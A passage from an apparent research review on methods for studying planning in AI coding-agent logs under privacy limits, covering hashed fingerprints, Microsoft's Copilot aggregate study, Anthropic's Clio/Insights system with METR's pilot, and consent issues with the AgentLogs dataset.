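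Phase coding works less well, because a tool's name often doesn't show what the agent used it for. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, but it also relies heavily on Bash, which can run any command. In Codex, searching, testing and installing a package can all appear as `exec_command`. Comparing phases in the two products would therefore partly measure differences in how their tools are named. The file path is also removed, so an analyst can't tell whether an edit changed a test or the application.

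The character counts can hint at repetition. In the illustration, the agent runs the same test command six times, so all six inputs would have the same length, as would the four results with the package error. But different commands can also have the same length. Replanning is even harder to detect, because the length of a to-do list doesn't show what the agent changed in it.

The pseudonyms don't remove every risk. The sessions come from the daily work of only 43 people, and each pseudonym links all of one person's sessions. Someone who knows when a colleague was working, perhaps from the times of public commits, might be able to identify that colleague.

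### Fingerprints instead of text

Hashing would preserve more information than deleting the text. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that is the same every time for that text and can't be directly converted back. If a dataset contained fingerprints of each tool call's input and output, an analyst could count exact repeats of a call and its result. In the illustration, steps 5, 6 and 9 would count as repeats, as they do in the full log.

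This works only if the texts are identical, because changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. The owner of the logs has to remove details that vary, such as running times, before hashing, because nobody can remove them afterwards.

Fingerprints can also leak information, because an outsider can hash a list of likely texts and look for matches in the dataset. This would reveal common commands, well-known file names and any secret with few possible values, such as a four-digit code, which has only 10,000.

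Mixing a key into the hash prevents this kind of guessing as long as the key stays secret. Using a different key for each session also stops outsiders from seeing that two sessions used the same file, but researchers can no longer compare sessions. Repeats within a session remain visible either way. A fingerprint that appears after nearly every edit probably belongs to a test command, and an outsider who knows part of the session from another source may be able to work out more.

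Fingerprints don't help with phase coding because they don't show what a command does. The owner could label the phases before hashing and publish the labels too, but outsiders would have to trust the labels.

### Why totals lose the order

The Copilot study covers far more work than TraceLab, with 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. Microsoft's data included the time and duration of each model and tool call, token counts, model and tool names, and whether each call succeeded. The data contained no prompts, code, model output or tool arguments. Liu and colleagues could see the order of the calls but published only totals, distributions and an example.

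One of these totals concerns declared plans: the tool `update_plan_progress` accounted for 2.3 percent of tool calls. If this share applies to all 774.7 million calls in the dataset, agents used the tool almost 18 million times, or about 1.3 times per session. This average doesn't show how many sessions had a plan, because it could mean that most sessions had one or two updates, or that a tenth had 13 each and the rest had none. It also doesn't show whether agents changed their plans or only marked items as done.

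Liu and colleagues also sorted turns into six types by the tools used, number of model calls and token use. One type, with 9.1 percent of turns, had many tool failures and a median of 36 model calls. They call these turns retry loops, which may be misleading because nobody can tell without the tool calls' arguments whether an agent repeated a command or corrected it. The published example could be a sensible local repair, in which the agent builds the program, checks the errors, runs a command that fails, checks the errors again, edits a file and builds again.

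The 9 percent is the size of one group of turns, although the study's summary also presents it as the share of turns with tool failures. Turns in the other groups probably contain failures too, because the least reliable tools, including the one that runs commands, had success rates as low as about 73 percent.

Most measures of planning depend on the order of events, which totals don't preserve. Suppose one agent searches the code (N), runs a new test to reproduce the bug (R), edits the code (P) and runs the test again (V). Another searches (N), edits (P) and then runs its new test twice (V V). Both have one search, one edit and two test runs, so the totals don't show that only the first agent reproduced the bug.

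Longer logs lose much more. The illustration has one search, two opened files, one written test, six test runs, two edits, one installation and one submission. Even if the submission must come last, these actions could have occurred in

13! / (2! × 6! × 2!) = 2,162,160

different orders.

A company can avoid this loss by measuring each sequence before it adds up the results. It could publish the number of turns with the sequence N R P V, for instance, or compare how often agents change phase after failed and passing tests. But outsiders can use only the measures the company chose, because they can't calculate new ones from the totals.

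### Letting a model read the logs

Anthropic has a system that lets outside researchers choose what to measure without seeing the logs. Its original name was Clio, and it is now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues describe the original version, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) covers the current one. The system works as follows:

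1. A researcher writes a question to ask about every conversation, such as what task the user is working on. Anthropic's other examples include how many times Claude corrected itself, which is close to a question about replanning.
2. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the question. For open questions, Clio's instructions ask for at most two sentences without names or other identifying details. A program can answer simple questions, such as how many messages the user sent.
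3. The software converts each open answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers. Claude then writes a name and description for each group. If the answers are numbers or choices from a list, the software just counts them.
4. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. It may also merge small groups.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

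Tamkin and colleagues tested how well this protects privacy. The share of texts with private information fell from about 10 percent in the original conversations to 1.5 percent in Claude's answers, and they found no private information in the group descriptions. A model also made these ratings, but it was right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

The system also assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct one of 20 topic categories. But Anthropic warns that these tests don't cover questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether an agent changed its plan. Tamkin and colleagues found that the summaries' main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations with several topics. Long sessions are the most useful for studying planning, so this fault could matter a lot.

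The wording of a question can also create false results. If a researcher asks why the agent abandoned its plan, Claude tends to give a reason for every session, including those where the agent finished its plan or never had one. Anthropic therefore recommends adding an option for cases where nothing notable happened. It also recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups of open answers.

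The minimum group size makes rare events hard to study in detail. In an invented example, 5,000 of 250,000 sessions contain replanning, and a researcher wants to compare them by two models, ten kinds of task and five kinds of error. The 100 combinations would average 50 sessions each, so if the minimum were 100 sessions, most of them would be left out of the results. With fixed categories, a researcher can sometimes recover a missing count by subtracting the other counts from the total. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

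Anthropic's safety staff have more access than outside researchers. When the company uses Clio to investigate abuse, it does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. Policy therefore sets the limits on outside researchers, and the same system could support more detailed studies.

### METR's study of Claude Code

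Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used the system to run their own studies. One group, the AI evaluation non-profit METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after the release. METR received the combined results but did not see any transcripts.

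All the conversations came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the sample leaves out much commercial work, where private code and long projects are probably more common. The results may also not hold for consumers who did not agree to share their data.

Each group first tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where it could compare Claude's answers with the original text. It could then revise the questions once more before the full run. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results in the full run. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had caused this problem.

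WildChat would be an even poorer test for questions about planning, because it contains chats rather than long sequences of tool calls. A collection of real coding sessions, such as SWE-chat, would be better.

METR asked how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. It had already studied this in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), using the ratio

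time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

If a task takes 30 minutes with an agent and would have taken two hours without one, the factor is 4. In the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI with how long they actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

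A correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude's estimate was double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect but every factor would be twice what it should be. A comparison between models would still be fair if the error was the same for both. It might be unfair if users gave the newer model harder tasks and Claude overestimated those more. METR has not finished its analysis, and the results reported so far don't cover planning.

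METR's proposal resembled Anthropic's own study of expertise in Claude Code, so METR's study gives a second view of that subject. Anthropic could review the publications only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that might help people misuse Claude. It also checked the groups before sharing them, and removed or edited 1.8 percent of METR's groups, covering 2.96 percent of the conversations.

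Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results of all three studies and failed, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. A study of planning could have the same problem, because a harness's standard instructions often contain such phrases. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more rare events.

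### Labels that outsiders cannot check

To find out how often a label is wrong, somebody has to read a sample of the logs. METR did this in its earlier study, which separated messages typed by people from messages written by a model. It checked 100 messages classed as human from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. This is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent for that user, which was good enough for METR's purpose. In the pilot, METR couldn't check the Claude Code conversations this way. Anthropic acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text.

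If Claude classified 5 percent of sessions as containing replanning, outsiders would have no way to estimate how many cases it had missed or wrongly included. This matters more for planning than for simple topics because LLM judges' labels for planning can differ greatly from people's, as the section on reliability showed.

A company could reduce this problem by adding artificial logs with known changes of plan to the sample and reporting how many of those changes the model finds. Authorised employees could also label a random sample by hand and publish their agreement with the model, as Tamkin and colleagues did for the summaries of 200 conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the employees, but they would have an error rate. Testing the same question on public logs would also help, although the error rate might differ in private ones.

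### Public logs and consent

Full public logs avoid these problems because anybody can check the labels. But Richards and colleagues collected most of the logs in AgentLogs without asking the developers for consent to use them in research. They justify this by pointing out that GitHub already shows the logs on each public repository's Agents tab, and by citing GitHub's policies, which they read as allowing any method of collecting public data.

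The scientific case for this approach is strong. AgentLogs covers about 50 times as many repositories as SWE-chat and includes failed runs that developers might never have chosen to share. Researchers can also use the dataset to ask new questions and check each other's answers, which they can't do with only a company's published results.

The main objection is that developers who make something visible haven't necessarily agreed to every use of it. A developer who assigns a task to an agent may expect others to see the finished code without realising that they can also read the output of every command. Even a developer who knows this may expect only people interested in the project to look. A dataset makes it much easier to search 75.6 million log entries for access keys, or to find everything that one person has asked an agent to do. GitHub's policies don't settle whether developers would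 accept this. Richards and colleagues also collected the logs through an undocumented interface, which few developers could have expected.

The dataset leaves out users' real names, email addresses and profile texts, but it includes their GitHub usernames, which often identify them. Richards and colleagues hid the usernames in a screenshot in their paper, so they apparently saw a reason to protect them. The privacy measures they describe apply to the user profiles, while the logs include prompts, tool arguments and results. If a developer deletes a log from GitHub, copies of the dataset will still contain it.

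Collecting the logs for research seems justified, but publishing them with usernames is harder to defend. Research on planning rarely depends on who a developer is, so using pseudonyms would have little effect on it. Pseudonyms would offer limited protection while the originals are still public, but they would make it harder to search for a person and would help if the originals were later deleted. Richards and colleagues could also scan the logs for access keys and remove sessions when developers object. A stricter solution would be to share the full text only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone, which would still allow independent checks of the labels.
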